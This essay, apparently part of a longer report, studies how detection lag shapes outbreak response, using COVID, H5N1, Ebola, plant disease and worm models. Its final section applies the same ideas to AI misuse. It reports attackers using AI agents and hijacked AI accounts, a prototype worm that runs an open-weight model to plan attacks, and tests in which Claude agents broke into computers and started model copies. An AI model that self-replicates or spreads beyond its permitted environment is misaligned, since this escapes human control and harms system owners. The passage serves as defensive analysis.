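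A rising reporting rate can mean that surveillance has improved, that the outbreak has slowed, or both. Under the formula, if the Wuhan outbreak had slowed to a doubling time of two weeks, the reporting rate would have gradually risen from about 5% to about 11%, even if doctors had diagnosed patients no better and no faster.

### Outbreaks that spread unseen

The Seattle area had an early warning of COVID-19. On 19 January 2020 a traveller from Wuhan went to a clinic in Snohomish County, just north of the city, and became the first confirmed case in the United States. But until 27 February, federal guidance prioritised testing people who had travelled to an affected area or met a known patient. On 28 February a test found the virus in someone from the local community.

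In *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in Washington state*, Bedford, Greninger and colleagues (2020) used viral genomes to estimate how long the virus had been spreading there. The virus picks up about two mutations a month, so the number of differences between two samples gives a rough date for their common ancestor. Of 455 viruses collected in the state by mid-March, 384 belonged to one closely related group, probably from a single introduction. That group's common ancestor dated from about 2 February (95% range 22 January to 10 February). Bedford and colleagues concluded that the virus had been spreading for three to six weeks before anyone found it in a non-traveller.

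Those three weeks of uncertainty matter because the estimated doubling time was 3.4 days. At that pace, one infection would become about 70 after three weeks and more than 5,000 after six.

Researchers also tested stored samples from people with coughs and fevers, many of them from routine clinical testing. All 5,270 samples from 1 January to 20 February tested negative, and the first positive one dates from 21 February. This doesn't contradict the genomes, because a small outbreak could easily have been missing from the collection. Even if one in every 1,800 such samples had contained the virus, there would have been about a 5% chance of all 5,270 being negative.

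Seattle also shows that the 1/p rule fails when p is close to zero for a whole group of people. The testing guidance made p very low for anyone who had caught the virus locally, however ill they became. An outbreak can keep growing in such a group until somebody changes the testing rules or finds a case by chance.

*Molecular evidence of SARS-CoV-2 in New York before the first pandemic wave* reports finding the virus in stored samples collected six to eight weeks before the city's surge of cases in spring 2020. This is limited evidence of a long unseen outbreak because, without complete genomes, the researchers could not determine whether those early infections led to the surge or died out.

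Bird flu spread in American dairy cattle for months before a laboratory identified it. In *Emergence and interstate spread of highly pathogenic avian influenza A(H5N1)*, Nguyen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) concluded that the virus passed from a wild bird to cattle once, in late 2023. Their best estimate is that the common ancestor of the cattle viruses dates from 10 November 2023, with a range of 4 October 2023 to 22 January 2024. In late January 2024, vets noticed that some cows were eating less and producing less milk. A national laboratory confirmed H5N1 on 25 March.

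That makes about 19 weeks in total, on the best estimate, and vets had noticed something was wrong for roughly the last eight. Researchers had rarely documented this type of flu in cattle, so there was little reason to test for it. Meanwhile, farmers moved cattle without symptoms from Texas to other states, and some of those animals later tested positive. Samples collected by 8 April came from 26 dairy sites in eight states.

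Undetected spread happened again after the danger was known. Pekar, Gangavarapu and colleagues estimate in *The emergence and molecular evolution of H5N1 influenza viruses* that another strain entered cattle in late 2024 and spread for months before detection. By then the US Department of Agriculture was building up a national milk testing programme, which identified the strain in early 2025. In December 2025 the programme found a further introduction from wildlife, in a Wisconsin herd. The herd had shown no illness and no drop in milk, so vets waiting for sick cows might never have found the infection. Even with routine testing, it went undetected for several weeks, according to *Isolation and characterization of a clade 2.3.4.4b genotype D1.1 H5N1 virus*, a study of that herd's virus.

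*Known pathogen, unprepared system* describes how laboratories in the Ebola outbreak in eastern Congo at first used a rapid test for the wrong species of the virus. Samples from a health worker who fell ill in late April 2026 came back negative, and the national laboratory in Kinshasa did not identify the Bundibugyo species until 14 May. With that rapid test, p was close to zero, as it was for patients in Seattle who had not travelled.

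The lag also looked much shorter at first. Akem and Oben (2026), in *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease*, give 24 April as the earliest documented start of symptoms, 20 days before the laboratory result. Sequencing later moved the estimated start of the outbreak back to February. Early estimates of a lag are often too short, because investigators begin with the patients they know about and find earlier cases later, if at all.

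Records of this outbreak were incomplete, but how incomplete depends heavily on whether suspected cases count. *2026 Bundibugyo virus outbreak* (Houldcroft, 2026) gives eight confirmed cases by 18 May and also lists 246 suspected cases. Imperial College London (2026) estimates that there had been about 400 to 900 cases by 20 May. Two methods gave similar results, one based on infected travellers who had reached Uganda and the other on suspected deaths. Confirmed cases were therefore only 1% to 2% of the estimated total, but including suspected cases would raise the share to between 28% and 64%.

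A modelling group cited by ECDC, the European Union's disease control agency, estimated that by mid-June true infections were still 3.0 to 10.2 times the reported number. WHO (2026) said on 17 November that the outbreak had passed 11,000 reported cases and 5,400 deaths.

### The 7-1-7 target

The 7-1-7 target allows seven days for detection, one for notification and seven for the early response. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics*, a study of Cambodia, explains that the early response consists of seven actions, including an initial investigation and an analysis of how the disease is spreading, so a country can't meet the target just by sending a team. According to Resolve to Save Lives' *7 1 7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in 5 countries*, half the world's countries have adopted the target or are moving towards it.

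Outbreaks keep growing during the eight days that the target allows after detection, and this action delay multiplies their size by a further e^(rD). At the growth rate that Czuppon and colleagues used for Alpha, eight days would multiply the outbreak by 1.8, and the 162 infections at first detection would become about 300. At the Wuhan rate, eight days would multiply it by 4.2. A country could therefore meet the target for notification and response in both outbreaks and still face outbreaks of very different sizes.

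Recent results vary a lot between countries and diseases. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 data insights* (February 2026) covers outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases such as measles and yellow fever in 12 countries. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covers Thailand, and *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* covers Liberia, both for January 2024 to June 2025.

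| Outbreaks or events | Detected within 7 days | Notified within 1 day | Response complete within 7 days | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine-preventable diseases, 12 countries (109) | 73% | 78% | 39% | 23% |
| Liberia (134) | 71% | 98% | 59% | 43% |
| Thailand, all events (1,435) | 85% | 73% | 83% | 50% |
| Thailand, dangerous or emerging diseases only (221) | 71% | 90% | 99% | 63% |

In outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases, the response is clearly the slowest part. The 7-1-7 Alliance found that countries completed the response on time in 39% of these outbreaks, compared with 60% of others. Detecting measles faster would help less if vaccinators still arrived late.

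Thailand's results for dangerous and emerging diseases show the opposite problem. Officials almost always responded on time once they knew about these events, but they took more than seven days to detect 29% of them. These diseases are the most like the ones in Seattle and Congo, where most of the delay came before anyone knew what to respond to.

The Thai figures also leave out events with missing dates. Only 58% of the 1,435 events had enough information to judge all three targets, and the badly documented ones may well have missed the targets more often.

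Many of the events in these studies involved diseases that doctors already knew how to diagnose, which partly explains why detection figures were 71% to 85% even though some outbreaks spread unseen for weeks or months. In Thailand, for example, the median time to detection was zero days.

The figures also make detection look better than it is, because they include only outbreaks that somebody eventually found. An outbreak that died out or is still spreading unnoticed isn't counted as a failure to detect within seven days. And investigators have to date the start of each outbreak from the cases they have found. In Congo, 11 days passed between the earliest documented symptoms and 5 May, when WHO learned of unexplained deaths, according to *The 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*. Detection missed the seven-day target by four days at most if counted from those symptoms, but by about two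 months or more if counted from February.

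## How detection lag changes the best response to an outbreak

When officials learn that an outbreak has spread undetected for two months, the best response depends on how many people are infected now and how soon anyone can act. Officials may look harder for the next outbreak, spend more on finding cases in this one, or give up on containment and restrict everyone. A longer lag justifies some of these changes, but only under certain conditions.

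### How often to look

Suppose that inspectors check for outbreaks every T days, that each inspection costs c, and that an inspection always finds an outbreak if there is one. Inspections then cost c/T a day. Outbreaks arise at a rate of λ a day, each from a single infection, and grow at rate r. An outbreak can start at any point between two inspections, so on average it has half the interval to grow, and when rT is small its average size at the next inspection is about 1 + rT/2. It then grows by a factor of e^(rD) during the action delay D, after which the response stops it. If each case does harm h, the total cost per day is:

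c/T + λh e^(rD) (1 + rT/2)

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest when c/T² = λhr e^(rD)/2, which gives the best interval:

T ≈ √(2c / (λhr e^(rD)))

Inspections should therefore be more frequent when the action delay is longer. If the outbreak doubles every seven days, it doubles during a seven-day delay and grows eightfold during a 21-day delay. Because growth during the longer delay is four times as large, the best interval between inspections is half as long.

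For example, suppose that an inspection costs $500, ten outbreaks begin each year and each case does $10,000 of harm. The formula gives an inspection every 4.3 days if the action delay is 7 days and every 2.1 days if it is 21. (Without the approximation for small rT, the best intervals are 3.8 and 2.0 days.)

But inspecting twice as often offsets very little of the added cost of a slower response. With the 7-day delay, inspections and outbreaks together cost about $800 a day. If the delay rises to 21 days and the inspection schedule stays the same, the cost rises to about $2,790. Inspecting twice as often lowers it only to about $2,670, because most of the growth now happens after detection. In this example, it would be worth paying up to about $1,900 a day to bring the action delay back to 7 days.

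Real tests also miss outbreaks. *Optimal environmental testing frequency for outbreak surveillance* (Olejarz, Oliveira Roster et al., 2024) studies programmes that test sewage or trapped mosquitoes at regular intervals. Each infection has a small chance s of showing up in a given sample, so larger outbreaks are easier to detect. When s and rT are small, the best interval between tests is about √(sc/(λhr)), which halves if s falls from 4% to 1%. A less sensitive test should therefore be run more often, at least if each test costs the same.

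Olejarz and colleagues assumed that an outbreak stops as soon as a test detects it. To account for spread after detection, they suggest raising the cost per case. Multiplying that cost by e^(rD) does this, where r is the outbreak's growth rate and D is the delay between detection and response. The best interval between tests then also halves when the delay rises from 7 to 21 days.

Even at a fixed growth rate, a longer lag doesn't always mean a larger outbreak, because chance also affects the size. In one simulated run, a test found one outbreak after about 33 units of time, when it had reached 61 infections, another after about 44, with 116 infections, and a third after about 69, with 32 infections.

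Because of the square root, officials who overestimate the harm per case by a factor of four will test only twice as often as they should. The action delay is in the exponent, so a mistake about it can matter more. With a seven-day doubling time, a two-week error has the same effect as that fourfold overestimate. Olejarz and colleagues also found that testing too rarely becomes very expensive if some new diseases may grow unusually fast.

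### False alarms

Neither formula includes the cost of a false alarm. *Optimal sampling frequency and site selection for wastewater and environmental surveillance* (Impalli, Bergland and colleagues, 2025) includes it in estimating the *value of information*, which here means how much money better-timed decisions would save. The study simulated two connected towns of 5,000 people. On each testing day, a town took ten sewage samples, and one positive sample shut down both towns.

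When people moved between the towns often enough, testing one town frequently cost less than testing both less often, because an outbreak in either would soon reach the other. But when 2% of samples gave false positives, testing both towns was best again, and the total cost rose.

If each sample has a 2% false positive rate, ten samples have an 18% chance of producing at least one false positive on a day with no outbreak, but only a 1.6% chance of producing two or more. This helps explain why Impalli and colleagues found that requiring two positive samples before a shutdown lowered the total cost. The two-sample rule also made more frequent testing worthwhile. Requiring three raised the cost again because it led towns to ignore too many real outbreaks.

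The two studies differ on whether to test at all. In the model by Olejarz and colleagues, an outbreak keeps growing until a test finds it, so never testing is infinitely expensive. Impalli and colleagues capped each outbreak at the size of the population. In their simulations, it was sometimes cheapest to do no surveillance, because it cost too much to set up or because false alarms were too frequent and expensive. They also assumed that a shutdown was immediate and fully effective, so a slow response would reduce the value of surveillance in their model, even though it shortens the best interval between tests under the interval formula. These results are compatible, because a programme may need frequent testing to work well and still not be worth its cost.

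In *A binary prototype for time-series surveillance and intervention*, Olejarz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) studied when a warning should change what people do. They modelled a system that is either normal or abnormal each week and a test that is sometimes wrong. If there is an outbreak in 10% of weeks and the test is right 90% of the time, the chance of an outbreak is 50% after a positive result and about 1% after a negative one. It then makes sense to follow the test only if a week of precautions costs between 1% and 50% of the harm it would prevent. If precautions cost less than that, people should take them every week, and if they cost more, people should never take them, so in either case the test is a waste of money.

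In this model, ignoring an outbreak one week doesn't make it larger the next. That assumption is reasonable for advice to avoid mosquito bites, but not for a decision about a lockdown, because officials who wait for a clearer signal in a growing outbreak give the disease more time to spread.

*Individual and population level uncertainty interact to determine the performance* (Arnold, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compared fast, imperfect tests with slow, accurate ones for measles. The imperfect tests gave some false positives for people whose fever and rash came from other illnesses. Each testing system issued an alert when the seven-day average of positive tests passed a threshold. Its score was the average of the share of outbreaks it caught and the share of its alerts that were correct.

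When the other illnesses were steady, rapid tests with 85% or 90% accuracy scored about 90%, the same as perfect tests. A perfect test whose results took 14 days scored about three points lower than one with immediate results, and its alerts came about 12 days later. An outbreak that doubles every week would more than triple in those 12 days, so the rapid test is the better choice in these conditions.

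The rapid tests did worse when the other illnesses came in waves of their own, as rubella does. When these illnesses were at least four times as common as measles, the rapid tests scored 80% or less, compared with about 93% for perfect tests. Testing more people could even lower the score, because it added more false positives. So it makes sense to give up some accuracy for speed only if the level of other illnesses is fairly steady. Officials who respond to a long detection lag by testing more people may get more false alarms and very little extra warning.

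### Finding infections and removing them

During an outbreak, a health department or forestry agency has to divide its money between finding infections and stopping them from spreading. Suppose a forestry agency has $10,000 a day, and it costs $300 to find an infected tree and $200 to cut one down. If the agency spends 60% of its budget on finding trees, it can find and remove 20 a day. If it spends 10%, it finds only three and leaves most of the remaining money unspent. If it spends 90%, it finds 30 but can afford to remove only five.

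*Balancing Detection and Eradication for Control of Epidemics* (Ndeffo Mbah and Gilligan, 2010) studies this problem in a model of sudden oak death, a disease that has killed millions of trees in California. Bay laurels spread the disease but seldom die of it. Coast live oaks catch it from the laurels and die, but don't pass it on. A manager who wants to save the oaks therefore has to find and remove infected laurels, with one fixed budget for both tasks.

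Ndeffo Mbah and Gilligan proved that the best culling policy is to remove as many of the detected laurels as the budget allows. But when the detection rate was low, the epidemic followed nearly the same course even under this policy as with no control, because most infected laurels stayed in the forest undetected.

Very high detection rates failed too, because they left too little money for culling. Only a narrow range of rates in between worked. At a detection rate of 0.1, the manager could control the epidemic and keep a healthy population of oaks. At 0.2, control worked at first, but the epidemic soon became too large to control with the money left for culling. A larger budget widened the range of detection rates that worked and raised the best rate.

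A long detection lag may therefore be a reason to spend a smaller share of the budget on detection. Ndeffo Mbah and Gilligan assumed that infected trees become cheaper to find as they become more common. If the agency in the example discovers its outbreak late and can find an infected tree for $50, it should spend only 20% of its budget on finding trees, which lets it remove 40 a day. But if the outbreak was missed because infected trees are hard to recognise, finding them may still be expensive, and spending so little on detection would be a mistake. The sudden oak death simulations weren't a direct test of such a shift, because each kept the detection rate constant. Culling also immediately followed detection in the model.

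Responding to a human disease also involves choosing whom to look for. In *Interventions targeting non-symptomatic cases can be important to prevent local outbreaks*, Lovell-Read, Funk and colleagues (2021) asked when it is worth searching for infected people without symptoms. They modelled a single infected traveller bringing COVID-19, with an R of 3, to a new place. About 60% of transmission came from people who hadn't developed symptoms yet or never would. These people were also much harder to find, and were isolated at a tenth of the rate for people with symptoms.

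For small programmes, the best policy was to put all the extra effort into finding people with symptoms sooner. Once a programme was large enough to cut the time to isolation for these people by 59%, it became worth searching for people without symptoms as well. The cheapest plan for bringing the chance of an outbreak down to 60% cut the time to isolation by 74% for people without symptoms and 76% for people with them.

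The benefit of searching for people without symptoms depended heavily on how long people were infectious before symptoms began. When this period lasted one day, cutting the time to isolation by 67% for people without symptoms lowered the chance of an outbreak only from 73.0% to 71.6%. The same effort directed at people with symptoms lowered it to 63.0%. Searching for people without symptoms helped more when the period was two or four days, because people without symptoms caused more of the transmission.

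Lovell-Read and colleagues found that, under every set of values they tried, ambitious programmes did best by dividing their effort between people who are easy to recognise and the rest. This is partly because their model assumes that each extra unit of effort on one group achieves less than the last, so it eventually becomes better to start on the other group. The exact switching point is therefore uncertain, but it is plausible that a programme should first find the people who are easy to recognise, and then search for the rest if they cause much of the spread. Whether to search for the rest also depends on why the outbreak went undetected, which the length of the lag doesn't show. If a closed clinic caused the lag, that is a reason to open it, but testing people who feel well makes more sense if the infections had no symptoms.

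### When to stop relying on containment

Containment takes staff for every case. Suppose a team can handle K active cases at once and would face n infections if control began today. If infections grow exponentially at a rate of r per day, they rise from n to K in ln(K/n)/r days, which is the longest further lag the team can tolerate. If n is 5, K is 40 and cases double every four days, the team can wait three doublings, or 12 days. If cases doubled every four weeks, the same team could wait 12 weeks. A lag of two months may therefore rule out containment for one disease but not for another.

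Adding staff gains less time than one might expect. Doubling the team in the first example adds only four days. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* describes a simulation in which health workers have to observe every traced contact for 14 days. Among outbreaks that grew large enough, the number of people under observation reached 800 after an average of 13.9 days and 8,000 after 22.5 days, so ten times the capacity added less than nine days.

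The limit of 12 days also assumes that officials know n, which they rarely do. If n averages 5 and follows the geometric distribution described earlier for size at first detection, there is about a 5% chance that it is 14 or more. The team would then have only six days, so a cautious plan should assume that about half the calculated time is available.

Researchers disagree about how suddenly containment fails once cases exceed testing and tracing capacity, but two papers describe a tipping point. In *Discontinuous epidemic transition due to limited testing*, testing and tracing suppressed an outbreak that would otherwise have had an R of 2.3. When R would otherwise have been 2.7, they reduced it only to slightly above 1, so cases grew slowly until the tests ran out. The outbreak then accelerated and infected about half the population. In *The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate*,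 once tracers have too many contacts to reach, delays grow and contacts infect others before tracers reach them. A short influx of infected travellers could push a stable system past this point, so health departments need some spare capacity even when tracing is working.

*A mathematical model to assess the effectiveness of test-trace-isolate-and-quarantine under limited capacities* reports a milder effect, in which overload speeds up the spread only moderately, but it leads to much the same advice. When many people are infected, improving tracing helps less, and without drugs or vaccines, stricter measures for everyone may be the only way to stop cases rising. These measures don't depend on finding infected people, so they still work when tracers are overwhelmed.

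Officials can also protect a team's capacity by reducing the number of new chains of transmission it must handle. According to *Inflow restrictions can prevent epidemics when contact tracing efforts are effective*, travel restrictions matter little if tracing capacity is unlimited, because either tracing works and there is no epidemic, or it fails and restrictions only slow the epidemic. When tracing works but has limited capacity, restrictions can prevent an epidemic by keeping tracers from being overloaded.

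For smallpox, the choice of response depends on both seed size and staff. In *ring vaccination*, health workers trace and vaccinate the people around each case rather than the whole population. Porco, Holbrook and colleagues (2004), in *Logistics of community smallpox control through contact tracing and ring vaccination*, simulated a town of 10,000 people with ten initial infections, and deliberately made the disease spread fast. They counted an outbreak as contained if it caused fewer than 500 cases in 250 days. When there were enough staff to trace and vaccinate 30 contacts a day, 26% of the outbreaks escaped containment, compared with only 1% when there were enough for 40.

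The best tactic also depended on the team's capacity. When the team could reach 40 people a day, it helped to trace contacts of contacts too, because this let vaccinators get ahead of the disease. When it could reach only 20, doing so made the outbreak worse, because it took staff away from the people at greatest risk. A team that discovers an outbreak late could therefore do harm by tracing more widely if the outbreak has already used up its capacity.

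Porco and colleagues also simulated 1,000 initial infections in a population of 100,000. Ring vaccination could still end the outbreak if there were enough staff. But they concluded that mass vaccination was justified in such cases, because so many people were at risk and no health department could trace contacts on that scale.

Responders can also give up on containment too early. *Ring Vaccination and Smallpox Control* (Kretzschmar, van den Hof et al., 2004) found that ring vaccination could succeed if doctors diagnosed cases quickly, but that contained outbreaks varied widely in size and duration. New cases several weeks into a response therefore don't prove that it is failing. A better reason to switch from containment is that active cases are approaching the number the team can handle, or that R is still above 1 even though the team is reaching everyone it should.

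Switching late means general measures have to last longer. For example, if cases double every four days and the measures begin eight days after the team reached its limit, there will be four times as many cases as the team can handle. If the measures then halve the number of cases every two weeks, they will have to last four weeks before the team can take over again. The faster cases grow relative to how fast the measures reduce them, the more time each day of delay adds to the restrictions.

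### When the plan should stay the same

A larger outbreak doesn't always require a different plan. In *Optimising and Communicating Options for the Control of Invasive Plant Disease*, Cunniffe, Stutt and colleagues (2015) modelled how large a circle of trees to remove around each one found with citrus canker, a bacterial disease that the United States spent more than $1 billion trying to eradicate from Florida between 1996 and 2006. Infected trees show no symptoms for about 110 days on average, so inspectors also removed apparently healthy trees nearby.

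In the model, 2,000 trees were placed at random in a square two kilometres wide, and two were infected at the start. Clearing too small a circle left hidden infections behind, while too large a circle destroyed healthy trees needlessly. A radius of 159 metres gave the lowest median loss, with 132 trees lost to disease or culling.

This best radius barely changed when more trees were infected at the start, but losses rose steeply. With 2.5% of trees infected at the start, or 50 trees scattered at random, managers eventually had to remove about 80% of all the trees, even with the best radius. Much of this loss occurs because 50 circles of that size, placed at random, would cover roughly 60% of the square before the disease had spread any further.

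In Cunniffe and colleagues' model, the best radius depends mainly on how far the disease is likely to have travelled from each visible case, not on the number of cases. Late discovery is therefore a reason to expect heavier losses and to have acted sooner, but not to change the radius. The capacity rule gives a different answer because it assumes that a team can handle only so many cases, whereas managers in this model can clear every circle they mark. If they lacked the equipment to clear them all, seed size would affect the plan as well as the damage.

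Two other considerations did change the best radius. Managers who wanted to avoid a very bad outcome, rather than minimise the typical loss, did better with 194 metres. Those who worried about the disease spreading to other areas also needed a larger radius, because they had to end the outbreak quickly. Culling too small an area could prolong it. When managers cleared only 63 metres around each case, the median outbreak lasted 3,200 days, or almost nine years.

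Delay mattered more than the quality of each inspection. Inspectors surveyed the trees every 90 days, recognised 80% of those with symptoms, and waited 60 days before removing them. Modestly lengthening either interval made losses noticeably worse, whereas the chance of recognising a sick tree had to fall a long way before it had much effect. Inspectors needed to spot only one infected tree in a cluster to clear all its neighbours, but a slow schedule gave every infected tree longer to spread the disease. Clearing the neighbours works well only if infections are close together. If the disease often jumps long distances, one detected tree is a poorer guide to where the others are, and culling was much more likely to fail in simulations with such jumps.

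A newer study seems to support the same priority, but its evidence is weaker. *Modelling plant disease spread via high-resolution human mobility networks* (Rao, Higgs and colleagues, 2026) used records of workers' movements between properties to simulate a bacterial disease that reached New Zealand's kiwifruit orchards in 2010. The study varied how much of a property had to be infected before the model counted it as a detected case. With a threshold of 20%, the final outbreak covered 56.1% of properties, compared with 53.4% at 80%. Rao and colleagues suggest that more sensitive surveillance does little by itself and that timely action after detection may be critical.

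The conclusion is reasonable, but the model's assumptions guarantee it. Nobody in the model acts after detecting the disease, so the threshold affects which properties are counted but not how the bacteria spread. The small difference between 56.1% and 53.4% illustrates that detection without action saves no orchards, but it can't be used to estimate how many orchards earlier action would have saved.

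## Whether AI misuse spreads, and by what routes

A late response lets an outbreak grow because each missed infection can cause others. AI misuse doesn't obviously work like this. Someone who uses a chatbot to write phishing messages doesn't turn the recipients into fraudsters, and ten people who do it may have no connection to each other. If AI misuse spreads, it must do so through something other than physical contact, such as a copied method, a resold account, a news story or a program that copies itself.

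### Three patterns of harm

If ten people a month start misusing a model, each for their own reasons, there will have been 10 campaigns after one month and 60 after six. In general, there will have been a × t campaigns after t months, where a is the number of new campaigns a month.

Now suppose that the same ten people start each month, but each campaign also prompts others at a rate of r a month. If N is the total so far, it grows by a + rN a month, which gives:

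campaigns so far = (a/r)(e^(rt) − 1)

If the number of new campaigns doubles every month, r is 0.693, and the total is 14 after one month and 909 after six.

| Total campaigns by the end of | Month 1 | Month 3 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spread | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Spread, doubling every six months | 11 | 36 | 87 |
| Spread, doubling every month | 14 | 101 | 909 |

Detecting misuse in month 6 instead of month 1 multiplies total misuse by 6 if it doesn't spread, and by 63 if it doubles every month. If it doubles every six months, the factor is about 8, so over this period slow spread is not much worse than no spread.

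These patterns are hard to tell apart early. With an average of ten independent campaigns a month, chance will produce 14 or more in about one month in seven. By month 3 the difference between 30 and 101 is clear, but only to someone who can see a good share of the campaigns. The totals include campaigns that have ended, so they overstate the seed size. Real growth would also slow as fewer willing people remained.

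Other misuse does all its harm at once. If a criminal uses a cloned voice to talk a company into sending $20 million abroad, the company loses the same amount whether it discovers the fraud after one month or six. Finding out sooner helps only if the company can still stop the payment or the criminal would otherwise try again. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* describes criminals who used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours. A weekly review of logs would have come too late to prevent that theft, although anyone who bought the login details could have kept using them until somebody changed them.

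### Copied methods, resold accounts and publicity

Attackers copy each other. Shai-Hulud, a self-copying program that steals software developers' passwords and keys, first appeared in September 2025. In May 2026 TeamPCP, the hacking group behind it, published the source code, and the first clones appeared days later, according to SecurityWeek's *First Shai-Hulud Worm Clones Emerge*. Dataminr reports that somebody published the code of a related program, Miasma, on 9 June. Security researchers at Unit 42 found that copycats had made it harder to attribute later attacks to TeamPCP. Copying can hide the seed size too, because responders can't tell whether they face one campaign or several.

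But Shai-Hulud spreads through stolen passwords and keys, which doesn't require an AI model. One of the fullest public records of AI misuse itself is a series of reports from Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) for February found that hackers were increasingly using AI to research targets, deceive people and develop malware. By May the group was describing "industrial-scale application" of AI models. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*, a summary by a member of the group, adds that it had for the first time found a criminal attacking an unknown software flaw with code that AI had probably helped to write.

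In late October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gave advice on defending against intruders who use ARTEX and similar frameworks, which are AI agents designed for security testing. Google's November report announced an "era of autonomous attacks". *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) describes three AI systems from that report. One could attack computers that lacked recent security updates, and it didn't need a hacker to direct each step. Attackers used another against organisations including US aerospace companies, and a third, which drew on an existing system called PentAGI, to look for weaknesses in organisations across Asia.

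These reports are good evidence that misuse is growing and that attackers adopt ready-made tools, but weaker evidence that misuse spreads from one group to another. Two groups that use the same public tool may have learned about it from each other, or each may have found it online.

Misuse can also grow because it has become easier. In a September report, Anthropic (2026) described misuse of its Claude models by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals seeking money and politically motivated individuals. According to CyberScoop's account of the report, AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers had over lone criminals. One case involved Chinese undergraduates who ran a workshop for producing software exploits. If hacking takes less skill, more people can start without help, so a rises even if r is zero. Other people's methods also become easier to use, which would raise r.

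Access to AI models is also for sale. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a booming trade in hijacked accounts and free trial credits. Techzine reports that one marketplace sold stolen access at 40 to 60% below the retail price. According to SecurityBrief, Google found that demand for logins to Gemini, Claude and AI coding tools had risen sharply and that average prices had more than doubled in 2026. Business Standard (2026) cites a case from May in which hijacked AI access produced nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes.

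One stolen account can serve many buyers, much as one contaminated well can make many people ill. Closing the well stops new cases unless the sick contaminate other wells. Similarly, account resale would resemble contagion only if stolen accounts helped people steal more accounts.

Some of the trade may work this way. Infosecurity Magazine reports that TeamPCP, which Google calls UNC6780, breaks into software projects, collects logins to AI tools and sells them to other criminals. Google also found a server that organised more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys to AI services. But nobody appears to have estimated R for this route, meaning the number of further thefts that one stolen account leads to. The price rise may mean that there are more buyers than accounts, in which case closing accounts would slow the trade.

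News coverage could prompt imitation even if nobody passes on a method. In September, Google's team predicted that TeamPCP's publicity, apparent success and published code would "likely spur adversary emulation", according to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. The clones seen in May followed both the publicity and the release of the code, so they don't show how many hackers would have acted on news coverage alone.

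Publicity also affects the records. Abraham and colleagues recount that an AI Incident Database blog post called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* reported in a headline that a "study" had found deepfake fraud on an industrial scale. Such a story may lead victims and journalists to look harder for deepfakes, so recorded cases could rise even if the number of frauds stayed the same.

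### Computer worms

A *worm* is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Worms are a useful case between disease and AI misuse. Each infected machine searches for others to infect, so R and r mean much the same as they do for a disease. But a person writes the worm, chooses when to release it and can start it on many machines at once.

In 2001 the Code-Red worm infected hundreds of thousands of computers in a very short time. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) examines how well any containment system could stop such an outbreak, depending on how fast the system reacts, how it contains the worm and how widely it is deployed. Heidemann's lecture slides on the study, also titled *Internet Quarantine* (2006), describe two methods of containment. *Blacklisting* means finding each infected machine and cutting it off. *Content filtering* means finding a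 pattern that identifies the worm and blocking whatever matches it.

The two methods have different deadlines. Suppose each infected machine infects two others an hour. Blacklisting contains the worm if defenders cut off every machine within 30 minutes of its infection, because R is then below 1. That deadline is the same whether the worm starts on one machine or on 100, but defenders have to meet it for each new infection.

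Content filtering has to succeed only once. If the filters cover the whole network and the aim is to keep the worm below 10,000 machines, defenders have 4.6 hours to act when it starts on one machine. A seed of 100 machines halves that to 2.3 hours.

A worm can realistically start on 100 machines. The Witty worm of March 2004 reached about 110 machines in its first ten seconds, which is far too many for a single starting copy. It eventually infected about 12,000, which takes fewer than seven doublings from 110 machines but nearly 14 from one. Whoever released Witty therefore gave it the kind of head start that an epidemic usually gets from a long detection lag.

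Many recent worms spread through the code packages that programmers share in public libraries such as npm. One of them, Shai-Hulud, uses a developer's stolen keys to publish infected versions of that developer's packages, which others then download. Its second wave, in November 2025, infected almost 500 packages and exposed more than 26,000 code repositories in less than 24 hours, according to CyberScoop's *Shai-Hulud worm returns stronger and more automated than ever before*. The 7-1-7 standard, which allows eight days for a response after detection, would be of little use against a worm that spreads this fast.

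The attacks continued in 2026. Unit 42 lists two campaigns in April, two waves in May and another attack on 1 June. SecurityWeek's *Over 100 NPM, PyPI Packages Hit in New Shai-Hulud Supply Chain Attacks* describes newer variants. Unit 42 also reports that another worm, ChainDrop, infected more than 400 packages with hundreds of millions of weekly downloads. The separate waves suggest that people keep relaunching these worms. If so, the total number of infections depends on how well each worm spreads and how often somebody releases one.

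Researchers have also built a prototype worm that uses AI to spread. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes how it takes over computers and uses them to run an open-weight model, which works out how to attack the next target. Older worms such as WannaCry relied on particular software flaws, so people could stop them by fixing those flaws. The new worm plans a different attack for each machine, so fixing one flaw would not stop it. Content filtering would probably be harder too if the attacks looked different each time.

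Size is one obstacle to such worms. Experts told Live Science that moving a large model's hundreds of gigabytes across a company's network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. Smaller models may avoid this problem. Anthropic's researchers got a program to split itself among 15 Android TV boxes and use a little computing power from each (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Worms*). The company warned that cheap, freely available models might be only months away from spreading across household devices on their own (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*).

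AI agents have quickly become better at copying models onto other computers. The Decoder describes tests by Palisade Research in which agents tried to break into a computer and start a copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4 succeeded about 5% of the time in May 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached 81% within a year. Claude can't access its own weights, so it copied an open-weight model called Qwen. The researchers had instructed the agents to do this, so the tests don't measure whether agents would try it on their own.

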